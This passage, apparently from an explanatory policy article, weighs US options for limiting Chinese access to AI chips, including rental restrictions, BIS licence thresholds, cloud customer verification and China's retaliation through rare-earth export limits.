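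| Publish competitive American open models | Little direct effect, though Chinese developers could learn from them | Little effect, because Chinese clouds can host them too | Less use |

Denying chips and restricting rentals work better together, because a ban on sales to China does less if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in Malaysia. Tan adds that blocking rentals would give Washington more bargaining power when it offers to sell chips slightly better than China's own, since Chinese companies would have fewer alternatives. But he thinks the United States can use the threat of cloud restrictions only once, and it has now done so.

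Selling older chips for use in China partly undoes the controls' effect on training. Trump has nevertheless suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. American companies would still have better chips, but Blackwells would greatly reduce Chinese providers' cost per token.

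BIS could design its licences for rented chips to restrict training more than hosting. Tan suggested in May that BIS review only clusters large enough to train a leading model, but the limit it chose is far lower. He gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwells through an Indonesian data centre, enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train a new one. If the chips were B200s, they would have been about seven times over BIS's limit.

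A low limit makes more sense if Washington also wants to protect American clouds from Chinese competition. If it cares mainly about training, BIS could license more hosting, but it would have to check what the chips were being used for. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* supports requiring cloud companies to verify their customers and report them to the government. That would identify who was using the chips, but it wouldn't always show what they were using them for.

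Checking might be easiest if the chips stayed in the United States. AI Frontiers suggests renting out more chips from American data centres instead of selling them abroad. American companies would earn money for longer, and could identify their customers and stop forbidden uses. Foreign users could still run Chinese models there if the operator allowed it. But this wouldn't suit a government that requires local data storage or fears depending on Washington.

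Tan points out that letting Chinese companies rent from American clouds would also give US intelligence agencies a chance to learn what those companies were training. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, but they are technically able to, and a Chinese developer might avoid American clouds for this reason.

Subsidies and open models carry less risk of Chinese retaliation than controls do. When Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and electronics, though American tariffs were also part of the reason. Tan notes that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. Beijing called the remote-access rule "economic coercion" and promised to protect its interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration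 moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Before then, Congress is due to vote on a defence bill that could require chip tracking and further restrict Chinese companies' remote access, according to The Straits Times.
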